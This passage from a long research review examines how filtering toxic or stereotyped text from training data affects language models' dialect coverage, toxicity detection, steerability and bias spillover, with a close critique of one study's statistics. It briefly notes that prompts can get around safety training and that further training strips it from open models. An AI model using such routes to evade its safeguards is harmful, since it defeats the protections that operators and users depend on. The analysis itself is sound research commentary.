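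Veloso and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to larger models. Larger models handle minority dialects better, but size doesn't reliably remove the disadvantage. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind reported that its Gopher models, at every size, had higher perplexity on tweets aligned with African American English than on tweets aligned with the other dialect tested. Perplexity improved with size at roughly the same rate for both dialects, so the gap remained.

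More capable models have also done worse at answering questions written in African American English (AAE). *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) found that all the model families it tested did worse on reasoning problems in AAE than on the same problems in standard English, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step narrowed its gap between AAE and standard English from about 0.116 to 0.043. Telling models to rephrase the question in standard English first did not close the gap, and it made the answers more expensive.

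These results don't identify filtering as the cause, because AAE is scarce on the web even before filtering. They are evidence against the assumption that a bigger model will make up for whatever a filter removed. The strongest models are now well ahead of the ones tested and may handle AAE better, but developers would have to train a copy without the filter to measure its effect.

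## Losing the ability to recognise and discuss offensive material

Deleting offensive text from training data may make a model worse at recognising slurs, stereotypes and requests to discriminate, and at explaining what is wrong with them. This *recognition loss* differs from the coverage loss that DeepMind measured for minority dialects and topics. Suppose a filter removed every antisemitic text from a collection but left all the histories, recipes and news about Jewish people. A model trained on the remaining text would predict ordinary text about Jewish people about as well as before, so the loss gap would be close to zero. But it might classify as harmless a post claiming that "a certain family of bankers" starts every war.

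### Two models and a postcard

Suppose engineers delete every text containing a racial stereotype from one model's training data, but keep those texts for an otherwise identical model and mark each stereotype as false. A pupil describes an old American postcard of a grinning Black boy with a slice of watermelon and asks both models what it means. The first model was trained on texts about postcards, children and fruit but not the stereotype, so it will probably describe a boy enjoying the summer. The second can explain that such cards mocked Black Americans as lazy and childish.

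Now the school uses both models to moderate its forum, and someone posts a watermelon emoji under a Black classmate's photograph. The filtered model has no basis for flagging it. It would do better with an openly hostile post, because it could detect the hostility from the other words.

The labelled model has drawbacks too. It can write the postcard's joke for anyone who asks, and it may have learned the association along with the label. Stranisci and colleagues found that real filters often miss explicit hate speech, so a model trained on filtered data would still see more offensive text than the filtered model described here. Researchers would have to measure how much of its ability to recognise offensive material a model loses when a filter removes only part of that material.

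### Toxicity filters and toxicity detection

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered copies of C4. They started from a copy made without C4's blocklist and used Perspective API to delete text that scored above one of five toxicity thresholds. Another copy was filtered with the blocklist, and another with an "inverse" filter that deleted the least toxic text. The filters targeted toxicity rather than stereotypes.

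The researchers tested recognition by training each model further on labelled examples of offensive and hateful text, then measuring its AUC on four test sets. They also had the models continue prompts, counted how often Perspective API classified the continuations as toxic, and tested the models on question answering. The table gives average changes relative to the model trained on unfiltered text.

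| Filter | Data kept | Toxicity detection | Toxic output | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% | +1.7% |
| Threshold 0.95 | 98% | −0.7% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% | −0.7% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% | −1.2% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% | −2.0% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% | −2.7% |
| Blocklist | 79% | −1.8% | −25.6% | – |

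The strictest filter halved toxic output but lowered the model's detection score by about a twentieth. Most of that drop came from DynaHate, a collection of hateful posts designed to be hard for classifiers. On its last round, AUC fell from 84.2 to 75.6. On ToxiGen, which covers subtle and implicit toxicity towards minorities, including stereotyping, AUC fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. The evidence that filtering harms recognition is therefore weaker for politely worded stereotypes than for hate speech.

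The smaller changes are also uncertain, because the researchers trained each model once. They report two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, which differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test. On the Pile, a more varied collection, the 0.3 threshold removed a similar share of the data but lowered detection by only 2.7%. Still, detection fell at every threshold on both collections, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain.

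A quality filter that deleted over half of C4 raised detection by 1.8% and question answering by 0.7%, so having less training data doesn't explain the drop in detection. The result also counts against Longpre and colleagues' suggestion that the smaller dataset may explain why toxicity filters hurt question answering. A likelier reason is that toxicity filters delete some good writing. Documents with high toxicity scores tended to be longer and have higher quality scores than documents with low toxicity scores, and in the Pile, books were the most toxic source and among the highest in quality.

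The further training on labelled examples didn't close the gap in detection, so a developer can't assume that brief training in content moderation will restore an ability lost through filtering. But the test only covers models trained as classifiers, and it doesn't show whether a chatbot would notice a slur in a conversation about something else.

In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on the toxic text itself improves a model's ability to recognise toxicity. They used OLMo 1B, whose training data had already been through Dolma's toxicity filter. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its training, replacing about 5% of the data with text from Reddit documents that had failed the filter. One version received the full documents and another only their non-toxic sentences.

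To measure recognition, the researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input, to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. The original OLMo wrote the least toxic text but did worst on this test. Adding the full documents improved recognition but adding only the non-toxic sentences did not, so the benefit came from the toxic sentences rather than Reddit's style or subjects. Recognition also kept improving as the researchers added more toxic text. Training the models to follow instructions raised every version's score, so ordinary chatbot training may restore some of the lost ability.

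### Adding toxic text on purpose

If toxic text helps a model recognise toxicity, it might also make toxicity easier to suppress later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this by training one-billion-parameter models on C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised 4chan's share of the total from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training two models at each level.

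Their explanation starts from how a model stores concepts. It represents many of them as directions in the space of its internal numbers, and there are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for a concept *i* as

entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts *j*

where each v is a direction of length 1. The result is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. Suppose the directions for toxicity and informal speech had an overlap of 0.9. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity would then also push it 0.9 units away from informal speech.

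Researchers trained toy models to represent 12 features in four dimensions. The features' entanglement averaged around 0.8, compared with 0.43 if they had been perfectly evenly spaced. A feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, but its entanglement fell sharply as the researchers added examples of it. They infer that a model trained on filtered text stores toxicity in a direction shared with unrelated concepts.

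Results from the larger models fit this, though the average effect is small. Li and colleagues trained probes on each *attention head*, a component that combines information from different words. On average, probes were about 0.7 to 1.2 points more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan data than on the C4-only model. The model with 4chan data also had more heads on which probes were very accurate, and these heads matter most for the next step.

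That step was steering, which here meant shifting the 30 most informative attention heads away from toxicity. The researchers also tried a prompt asking for respectful text, and DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows toxicity from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen's prompts, which concern minority groups, and on RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), which come from general web text. It also shows loss on ordinary web text.

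| | C4 only: ToxiGen | RTP | Loss | With 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | RTP | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

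Without treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the C4-only model, but for every treatment in the table, it was less toxic when both models received that treatment. The benefit of steering peaked at a 10% share of 4chan data and shrank at larger shares.

The 4chan model's advantage is smaller after accounting for the damage steering does to general language modelling. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the C4-only model gave similar losses (2.85 and 2.88) and similar toxicity on RTP (14.3 and 13.3), though the 4chan model was still much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8). Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, an 84% increase in perplexity. The DPO result is more persuasive because toxicity fell much further for almost the same loss.

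Li and colleagues overstate their results when they say they give a definitive answer on whether to filter toxic data. They added concentrated abuse to an already filtered collection rather than leaving a web collection unfiltered. They also scored toxicity with Perspective API, whose errors affect some groups more than others, and they didn't report stereotype scores. The experiment does show that a model's toxicity straight after pre-training is a poor guide to its toxicity after safety training.

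### A parallel from safety training

A model can also fail to recognise race when nobody has deleted text about it from the training data. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 before and after *alignment*, the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. Both versions had the same pre-training data, so the comparison does not test the effect of deletion.

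The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts. In the explicit ones, they asked the model whether it agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". In the implicit ones, they asked it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model should agree with almost none of the explicit statements and match "black" with the negative word half the time. Alignment reduced explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4%.

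To find out why, Sun and colleagues examined the internal representations of the smaller 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. In the ambiguous prompts, the aligned version represented "black" and "white" mainly as colours, while the unaligned version represented them as both colours and races. The researchers think that alignment taught the model to avoid bias when a question is about race, but that the model doesn't do so when it treats the words as colours. Consistent with this, when they trained the aligned 8B model on 431 examples in which the words referred to race, its implicit bias fell from 97.3% to about 42%, and its explicit bias fell too.

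A model that takes "black" for a colour and pairs it with "guilty" is arguably not stereotyping anybody. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial. But when they replaced the colour words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned 70B model's implicit bias was only 38.5%. The failure therefore seems limited to ambiguous wording, and the colour-word result is weak evidence of how the model treats people whose race is clear from their names.

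Deleting training data about a sensitive concept can likewise remove the model's cue for caution. The same repair may not work on a heavily filtered model, however. A few hundred examples were enough for Llama 3 presumably because it had learned about race in pre-training, and a filtered model would have less to build on.

### The case for deleting anyway

Attackers can get around safety training with carefully written prompts, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove it with further training. A model that never learned the unwanted material can reproduce less of it. Such a model is also safer for people who use it without further safety training. In the experiment by Longpre and colleagues, the strictest filter cut the share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation from 41.8% to 19.8%.

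There is also direct evidence that deleting toxic text reduces stereotypes. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained small BERT-like models on a 100-million-word collection in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting them all clearly lowered the combined score on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and made the model slightly worse at grammar and basic knowledge. Because weaker models tend to have lower stereotype scores anyway, they also tried deleting an equal number of non-toxic sentences instead. Performance dropped by the same amount, but the stereotype score did not fall as far.

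This is a better control than most studies of deletion have. But the two tests can't show whether the model still recognised stereotypes written by someone else. Results from such small models also may not carry over to larger ones, as *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found with quality filters.

The strongest evidence that deletion lasts comes from research on dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes 6.9-billion-parameter models whose developers had filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of such text, and their general abilities showed no apparent loss. An alternative safeguard added after pre-training quickly stopped working, even when the researchers trained the model further on harmless Wikipedia text.

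Stereotypes and insults are probably harder to keep out of a model than facts about a virus, which may appear in only a few specialised papers. A model can build an insult from ordinary words. After the strictest filter in the experiment by Longpre and colleagues, 55% of toxic prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation. Deletion therefore seems to make offensive output less common but not to prevent it.

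*Deep Ignorance* also found that the filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer. This is a weakness when the goal is to withhold dangerous information, but it could help with moderation, because a forum's owner could put definitions of slurs and stereotypes in the prompt. Nobody appears to have tested whether such definitions make up for any lost ability to recognise offensive material. In the audit by Chance and Chang, definitions did little to change how moderation systems judged reclaimed slurs, which gives some reason for doubt.

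### Why some developers filter lightly

Meta's *Llama 2* paper (2023) reported no additional filtering of its datasets and gave three reasons for leaving toxic text in. Meta wanted the model to be more useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech. It also wanted to avoid "accidental demographic erasure", because over-zealous cleaning can remove some groups' text. Finally, it said that models trained on less heavily filtered data needed fewer examples in safety training, and the DPO results of Li and colleagues lend some support to this last claim.

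Meta acknowledged that Llama 2 did not beat other models on toxicity tests before safety training, and speculated that light filtering was the reason. It advised developers to use the model only after significant safety training. Meta estimated that about 0.2% of its training documents were toxic, but it averaged the scores of each document's lines, so a long page with one vile paragraph could be rated non-toxic.

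This approach has not become standard. According to Wang and colleagues, Meta filtered toxic or sexual material from the training data for its next model, Llama 3, without disclosing the exact criteria. They also list Llama 3 among models trained on unfiltered or lightly filtered text, so the filter may have been mild.

Later reports describe filtering as a normal safety measure. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes deleting the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. Its classifiers were trained partly on labels from Arnett and colleagues, which cover violence and bias by race, gender, religion and disability, so this filter comes closer than most to targeting stereotypes. But it deletes 5% however much toxic text a language contains. If only 1% of the documents in a language were toxic, at least four-fifths of the deleted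 ones would not be toxic.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filtering sexual and other harmful content before pre-training, followed by separate safety training. Its developers plan to add detection tailored to individual harms. A narrower filter could keep more of the text that a model needs to recognise abuse, but outsiders would need details of the filter to check whether it did. *Deep Ignorance* notes that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content by 2025, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they judged whether it had worked.

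## Stereotypes that rise for other groups

Most of the filters described so far targeted toxicity, sexual content or low-quality text. Zheng and colleagues tested deletion aimed at stereotypes, and checked whether it also affected groups it did not target. Deletion nearly always moved the target group's score towards neutral. The other groups' scores moved both ways, and most of the movements are small enough to be due to chance, so the results give only mixed support to the paper's conclusion that removing stereotypes about one group often strengthens stereotypes about others.

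### Three ways of cleaning Wikipedia

Zheng and colleagues worked with a copy of the English Wikipedia from June 2023. Their six groups were women, men, Black people, white people, Christians and Muslims. They changed the text in three ways:

- They deleted the sentences about one group that a detector flagged as stereotyped.
- They deleted every sentence that mentioned the group, stereotyped or not.
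- They exchanged the names of groups within gender, race or religion, so that "female" became "male" and the reverse. Words for races and religions have no obvious opposites, so a language model wrote those replacements. At least two of three experts approved 96 of the 100 samples they checked.

Swapping names removes no text, which makes it a useful check on any explanation based on what a deletion took away.

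The detector had an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 0.98 out of 1 on CrowS-Pairs. It was probably less accurate on Wikipedia, because the first-stage detector that Görge and colleagues built lost about a quarter of its accuracy when it went from crowdworkers' sentences to real text.

The researchers trained two small models on the resulting text: TinyBERT, which has 14 million parameters and fills in missing words, and GPT-2, which has 124 million and predicts the next word. They either pre-trained a model from scratch or further trained a finished one, using all of the cleaned Wikipedia or 5% of it. GPT-2 failed to learn from scratch on 5%, which leaves seven combinations of model, training stage and amount of text. They also gave the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 one round of further training on a version of Wikipedia with no mention of women.

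They then used StereoSet's fill-in-the-blank items to measure a stereotype score for each of the six groups, and CrowS-Pairs to measure scores for gender, race and religion. A score of 50 is neutral on both tests.

### Which scores moved

The table shows StereoSet scores for TinyBERT after pre-training on all of Wikipedia without the flagged sentences about one group.

| Stereotyped sentences deleted about | Women | Men | Black people | White people | Christians | Muslims |
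|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (baseline) | 51.53 | 51.80 | 53.17 | 53.43 | 60.19 | 64.28 |
| Women | 49.96 | 50.59 | 53.64 | 55.28 | 57.72 | 60.92 |
| Men | 51.89 | 49.59 | 56.51 | 53.62 | 60.19 | 60.79 |
| Black people | 52.63 | 49.14 | 51.44 | 53.37 | 51.63 | 62.16 |
| White people | 51.56 | 48.97 | 52.23 | 53.07 | 56.48 | 62.19 |
| Christians | 53.00 | 49.67 | 51.17 | 55.65 | 57.72 | 61.43 |
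| Muslims | 52.02 | 51.76 | 53.07 | 56.05 | 56.48 | 61.14 |

The scores for all six target groups ended closer to 50. The largest rise for another group came from deleting stereotypes about men, which raised the score for Black people from 53.17 to 56.51. An engineer who checked only the overall StereoSet score would have missed this rise, because the overall score fell slightly, from 54.69 to 54.32. The same deletion lowered the score for Muslims by 3.49 points, more than the 3.34-point rise for Black people.

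The appendix has 14 such tables for the two kinds of deletion, with 84 scores for target groups and 420 for other groups. Of the target groups' scores, 77 ended closer to 50 than the baseline and one did not change. The other six all came from deleting every mention of men or of women, which left the score too far below 50, in one case at 41.41 for women. Of the other groups' scores, about 240 moved closer to 50 and about 160 moved away, only about 20 of them by more than two points.

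The effect on the targeted group is therefore far more consistent than the spillover to other groups. Some runs had no harmful spillover. Every group's score moved towards 50 when GPT-2 was trained on a version of Wikipedia with the gender words swapped, and again with a version that didn't mention Black people. In other runs, scores barely changed. After GPT-2 had further training on all of Wikipedia except stereotyped sentences about Christians, the score for Christians stayed at 60.32 and no other group's score moved by more than 0.6.

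Further training on text without mentions of white people raised TinyBERT's StereoSet score for Christians from 56.53 to 63.71. This was the largest harmful spillover from deletion on that benchmark.

Llama 2's results are closer to the models people use:

| | Women | Men | Black people | White people | Christians | Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70.72 | 65.48 | 64.14 | 67.70 | 69.75 | 59.50 |
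| After further training without mentions of women | 66.30 | 65.01 | 65.43 | 65.12 | 71.03 | 55.50 |

Zheng and colleagues present this run as evidence that side effects persist in large models. The scores for Black people and Christians rose by about 1.3 points each. But scores improved for three of the five untargeted groups, and the improvement for Muslims was three times as large as either rise.

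### Whether the results repeat

If deleting stereotypes about men makes models stereotype Black people more, the effect should appear in more than one experiment, and the study includes seven in which it could appear.

| Model and training | Share of Wikipedia | Baseline score for Black people | After deleting stereotypes about men | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT, pre-training | 100% | 53.17 | 56.51 | +3.34 |
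| TinyBERT, pre-training | 5% | 55.31 | 50.93 | −4.38 |
| TinyBERT, further training | 100% | 54.66 | 52.12 | −2.54 |
| TinyBERT, further training | 5% | 56.12 | 51.10 | −5.02 |
| GPT-2, pre-training | 100% | 55.59 | 52.75 | −2.84 |
| GPT-2, further training | 100% | 55.21 | 55.47 | +0.26 |
| GPT-2, further training | 5% | 54.94 | 56.74 | +1.80 |

The score rose three times and fell four times. Zheng and colleagues describe such reversals as evidence that side effects are unpredictable. They may be right, since a real effect could depend on the model and the training stage, but random variation would produce the same pattern.

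The paper's text does not always match its results. It reports that further training on 5% of Wikipedia, without stereotyped sentences about women, made TinyBERT's stereotypes about Christians and Muslims worse, but both scores fell slightly in the table. It also describes a rise from 48.10 to 49.59 as more stereotyping of men, although the score moved towards neutral. One column of the tables appears to be a copying error. For TinyBERT's further training on all of Wikipedia, all nine StereoSet figures are the same after deleting stereotypes about Muslims as after deleting every mention of Muslims, but the CrowS-Pairs results for the same two models differ.

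### Whether shifted proportions could be the cause

A filter that deletes sentences about one group also removes text about other groups, because a sentence can mention more than one. Zheng and colleagues argue that the resulting change in the mix of text about other groups cannot fully explain spillover, and they give two reasons.

If stereotypes about men and Christians often share a sentence, deleting either set should lower both scores. The paper instead reports an asymmetry, in which deleting stereotypes about men lowered the score for Christians, while deleting stereotypes about Christians made stereotypes about men much worse. The table above contradicts both results. The score for Christians stayed at 60.19 after stereotypes about men were deleted, and the score for men moved closer to neutral, from 51.80 to 49.67, after stereotypes about Christians were deleted. Someone may have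 mistaken the table's rows for its columns, since the cells that match the reported results are on the opposite side of the diagonal.

The same table does contain a real asymmetry. Deleting stereotypes about men raised the score for Black people, while deleting stereotypes about Black people brought the score for men closer to neutral. But shifted proportions can produce this too, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 600 sentences stereotype Black people and 400 contradict those stereotypes, so 60% are stereotyped. A sentence can stereotype men while contradicting a stereotype about Black people, so the filter for men might remove 50 of the 600 and 150 of the 400. The stereotyped share then rises to

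550 / (550 + 250) = 69%

Now suppose 30,000 sentences stereotype men and 20,000 contradict the stereotypes. The filter for Black people removes 100 of the 30,000 and none of the 20,000, so the stereotyped share for men falls from 60% to 59.9%. The two deletions have effects of different sizes and in opposite directions only because they change the proportions differently. Testing this explanation would require counting the stereotyped and contrary sentences about each group before and after each deletion.

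The argument from swapping is stronger, because exchanging the words for races should not change the balance of text about men, women and religions. On the simple explanation, their scores should therefore not move. Zheng and colleagues report that after pre-training on such text, TinyBERT stereotyped Christians more and leaned further against stereotypes of men. This again does not match the table, where the score for Christians fell from 60.19 to 58.86 and the score for men from 51.80 to 50.71. But some scores did move a long way. The score for Muslims fell from 64.28 to 56.52 in the same run, and when TinyBERT had further training on the swapped text, the score for men fell from 51.48 to 45.76.

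Swapping also changes some sentences about religion, as when "a Black pastor" becomes "a white pastor". But a few such sentences seem unlikely to have moved scores by six or eight points. Either another mechanism moved the scores or scores for these groups vary a good deal by chance.

The swaps did strongly affect the category they targeted. Zheng and colleagues replaced every reference rather than a random half, so text that had described women now described men. That should reverse a gender stereotype rather than remove it, and on CrowS-Pairs it apparently did. The gender score fell from a baseline of 51.15 to between 42.75 and 46.18 in all four TinyBERT settings, and to 40.46 in the GPT-2 model pre-trained on the swapped text.

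### Looking inside the models

Zheng and colleagues also looked for the cause in the models' *attention*. Each layer of these models updates its representation of a word by mixing in information from other words, and attention weights set how much comes from each. Attention rollout combines these weights across all layers to estimate how much each input word contributes to the final result. If deletion had made a model rely on different words, the rollout should have changed.

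Attention patterns changed little, even where stereotype scores moved. When TinyBERT was pre-trained without stereotyped sentences about men, its stereotype score rose by 0.36 points for women and 3.34 for Black people. Yet its attention patterns changed by almost the same amount on sentences about the two groups (0.050 and 0.049 on a standard measure of the difference between distributions). The size of the attention change therefore did not indicate the size of the spillover.

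This rules out little, because attention shows which words a model draws on, not what it predicts from them. Two models can give the word "Black" equal weight in a sentence and still predict different words after it. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis gives only surface-level insight. They also report no comparison between two models trained on the same uncleaned text with different random starting values, which would have shown how much attention patterns vary by chance. The largest change on one of their four measures, which compares the rank order of the words' contributions, was 0.30. Without that baseline, it is hard to call this small.

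### What the baselines were

A fair baseline for a model trained on cleaned text is a copy trained the same way on uncleaned text. One caption in the paper describes the TinyBERT baseline as the released model, but Zheng and colleagues probably did train matching baselines for the StereoSet test. The StereoSet baselines differ between the four TinyBERT settings, and the one for 5% pre-training is as poor at English as the models it is compared with.

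The CrowS-Pairs comparison apparently uses the same TinyBERT baseline in all four settings, since the baseline scores are identical in each (51.15 for gender, 65.24 for race and 46.67 for religion). No single model can be the right control for both pre-training on 5% of Wikipedia and further training on all of it.

Of the 60 TinyBERT models trained on altered text, 58 had a higher religion score than the baseline and 59 had a lower race score, whichever group the researchers had targeted. This pattern is far more likely to come from a mismatched baseline than from almost any deletion or swap making TinyBERT more biased about religion and less biased about race.

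It is safer to compare the altered models with one another. Among the six models that were each trained without mentions of one group, the model trained without mentions of Muslims had the lowest religion score in all four settings, 14 to 19 points below the average of the other five. This is good evidence that deletion affects its target. The model trained without mentions of Black people had the highest religion score in all four settings, between 71.43 and 76.19. This could be real spillover, and it is the most consistent example in the study. But it was found by searching through many comparisons, the four results share a random seed and a set of test sentences, and nothing similar appears with GPT-2 or on StereoSet.

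The largest shift among the comparisons whose baseline appears to match is also on CrowS-Pairs. GPT-2's religion score was 43.81 after pre-training on uncleaned text and 68.57 after pre-training without mentions of Christians. The test has 105 pairs on religion, so the model changed its preference on a net 26 of them. Zheng and colleagues do not discuss this result. It probably occurred because many pairs set a minority religion against Christianity, and a model that has rarely seen the word "Christian" assigns low probability to sentences containing it. The model then prefers the sentence about the minority, which is usually the stereotyped one. If so, the score rose because the model saw too little text about Christians, and it may not have learned stronger stereotypes about Muslims or Jews.

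The baseline for Llama 2 appears to be the model before any further training, so the comparison combines the effect of deleting mentions of women with the effect of more training on Wikipedia. Görge and colleagues found that further training on unfiltered text alone can account for much of an apparent improvement. It could also account for a rise of 1.3 points.

### How much scores vary between identical runs

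A *random seed* is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, mainly the model's starting values and the order of the training text. Zheng and colleagues ran every experiment once, with the same seed, and say they therefore claim only directional trends. However, a single run cannot establish the direction of a small effect either.

Other researchers have measured how much the scores vary when only the random seed changes. Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, pre-trained BERT, the model that TinyBERT imitates, five times with the same text and settings. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, scored ten copies of Pythia, a 410-million-parameter model that predicts the next word. The table gives the standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, in points.

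| | Five BERT-base runs | Ten Pythia runs | Gap that two runs exceed by chance one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, race | 1.1 | 1.10 | 3.0 |
| StereoSet, gender | 0.7 | 1.36 | 1.9 to 3.8 |
| StereoSet, religion | 2.8 | 2.74 | 7.6 to 7.8 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 4.7 | 2.25 | 6.2 to 13.0 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 2.5 | 1.31 | 3.6 to 6.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 8.0 | 1.74 | 4.8 to 22.2 |

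The last column follows from the others. If each run has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of σ√2 and exceeds 1.96 × σ√2 by chance one time in 20.

By this measure, the rise of 3.34 points for Black people is just outside the usual range for race as a whole. But the score for Black people uses only some of StereoSet's race items, and scores based on fewer items vary more. The table this rise comes from also has 30 scores for untargeted groups, so one or two would pass the threshold by chance. The rise of 7.18 points for Christians is within the range for religion. GPT-2's rise of 24.8 points on CrowS-Pairs is outside even the widest range in the table.

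The yardstick may be too strict because Zheng and colleagues gave all their models the same seed, which probably makes them more alike than runs with different seeds. Models given further training also start from the same finished model, so they have less room to drift apart, as GPT-2's almost unchanged scores suggest. But randomness still matters at that stage. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement rather than stereotypes, in models given further training with three different seeds. Some seeds produced scores near zero and others much higher scores, though the averages were stable.

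The Pythia figures may also overstate the noise. The ten copies are among 50 training runs by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *PolyPythias*, identifies two of the ten as outliers whose loss suddenly jumped during training. Those two have the lowest CrowS-Pairs scores of the ten, and without them the standard deviation of the overall score drops from 1.21 to about 0.73.

### How much a few test sentences can matter

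Retraining is one source of chance, and the choice of test items is another. With 105 pairs on religion, a score near 50 has a standard error of

100 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 105) ≈ 4.9 points

This describes how much the score would vary if the test's makers had collected a different 105 pairs. The calculation changes when two models answer the same pairs, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference between their scores. If they disagree on *d* of *n* pairs, and each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, that difference has a standard deviation of 100 × √*d* / *n*. With 30 disagreements in 105 pairs, that is 5.2 points. Disagreement is common, since Aribandi and colleagues found many items on which their five identical BERT runs split three to two.

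StereoSet has even fewer items on religion. According to Yahia and colleagues, its public fill-in-the-blank set has 79, compared with 962 on race and 255 on gender. A score for Christians or Muslims can use only some of those 79. In the GPT-2 tables, the score for Christians moves in steps of about 1.2 points, which suggests that it shifts by that much when the model changes its preference on one item. Llama 2's rise of 1.28 points for Christians may therefore reflect little more than a change on a single item.

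### Spillover, noise or bad tests

These numbers are consistent with three explanations of the shifts for untargeted groups. The deletions may have changed how the models treat those groups. The shifts may be training noise that would appear between any two runs. Or the models may have changed in a way that affects their bias scores but is unrelated to stereotypes.

Van der Wal and colleagues favour the last reading for their own results. They doubt that their models differed much in bias, and attribute the wide variation in gender bias between runs to small tests and poor items. They did not test this explanation, but there is other evidence that the tests are poor. Crowdworkers who checked samples for Nangia and colleagues confirmed 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items and 62% of the StereoSet items. The tests also give conflicting results. For religion, the five BERT-base runs averaged 68.9 on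 CrowS-Pairs, which indicates strong stereotyping, and 51.8 on StereoSet, which indicates almost none.

Changing the training data can produce the same contradictions. Yahia and colleagues scored 25 models, each with a billion parameters and trained on a different mixture of text. Removing Reddit from one collection brought the gender score closer to 50 on both tests, but moved the race score up on one test and down on the other. On StereoSet's religion items, the scores varied as much between the 25 mixtures (a standard deviation of 2.70) as between the ten Pythia runs that differed only in their seed (2.74). The two sets of models differ in size, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a single run is very weak evidence of how a change of data affects religious stereotypes. On the race items, the scores varied more between mixtures (1.76) than between seeds (1.10), so at least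 some of that variation probably comes from the data.

Yahia and colleagues also found that removing any one of several sources from the collection raised the religion score on StereoSet. They compared all of these models with the same single run on the full collection, so the rises could come from an unusually low score in that run rather than from spillover from each deletion.

Research on other methods makes real spillover more plausible. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four methods of reducing bias to ten finished models, targeting race, gender, religion or profession. None of the methods deletes training data. One adds an instruction to the prompt, two remove a "bias direction" from the model's internal numbers as it runs, and one edits some of its parameters. They measured iCAT, which combines the stereotype score with the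 model's ability to tell sense from nonsense. iCAT improved significantly for the target in 20.6% of cases and worsened significantly for an untargeted category in 31.5%.

Three of these four methods don't change the model's parameters, so training noise cannot explain their side effects. But iCAT also falls when a model gets worse at English, so a lower value doesn't necessarily mean more stereotyping. Religion had both the largest harmful and the largest beneficial spillovers. Chand and colleagues suggest that models' representations of religion overlap with those of race and gender. They also suggest a simpler explanation: religion had only 78 test items, so its scores vary more.

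Li and colleagues described overlap between a model's concepts, which is a good reason to expect a deletion to shift other groups' scores, but it doesn't predict whether a given group will be better or worse off. In the data from Zheng and colleagues, the effect on the target is real. The jump after removing Christians from GPT-2's training text is also real, but it may not reflect a stereotype, and most of the remaining shifts are indistinguishable from noise. The study is a good reason to measure untargeted groups after a deletion, but it doesn't establish that deletion usually harms them.

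### An experiment that could tell them apart

*The MultiBERTs* (2021) describes a study of gender bias that could serve as a template. The researchers took 25 copies of BERT, pre-trained with different seeds, and trained each one further on text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she". They then tested whether each copy still tended to match pronouns to the more common gender in each job. They measured this as a correlation with US employment statistics, where 0 would mean no such tendency.

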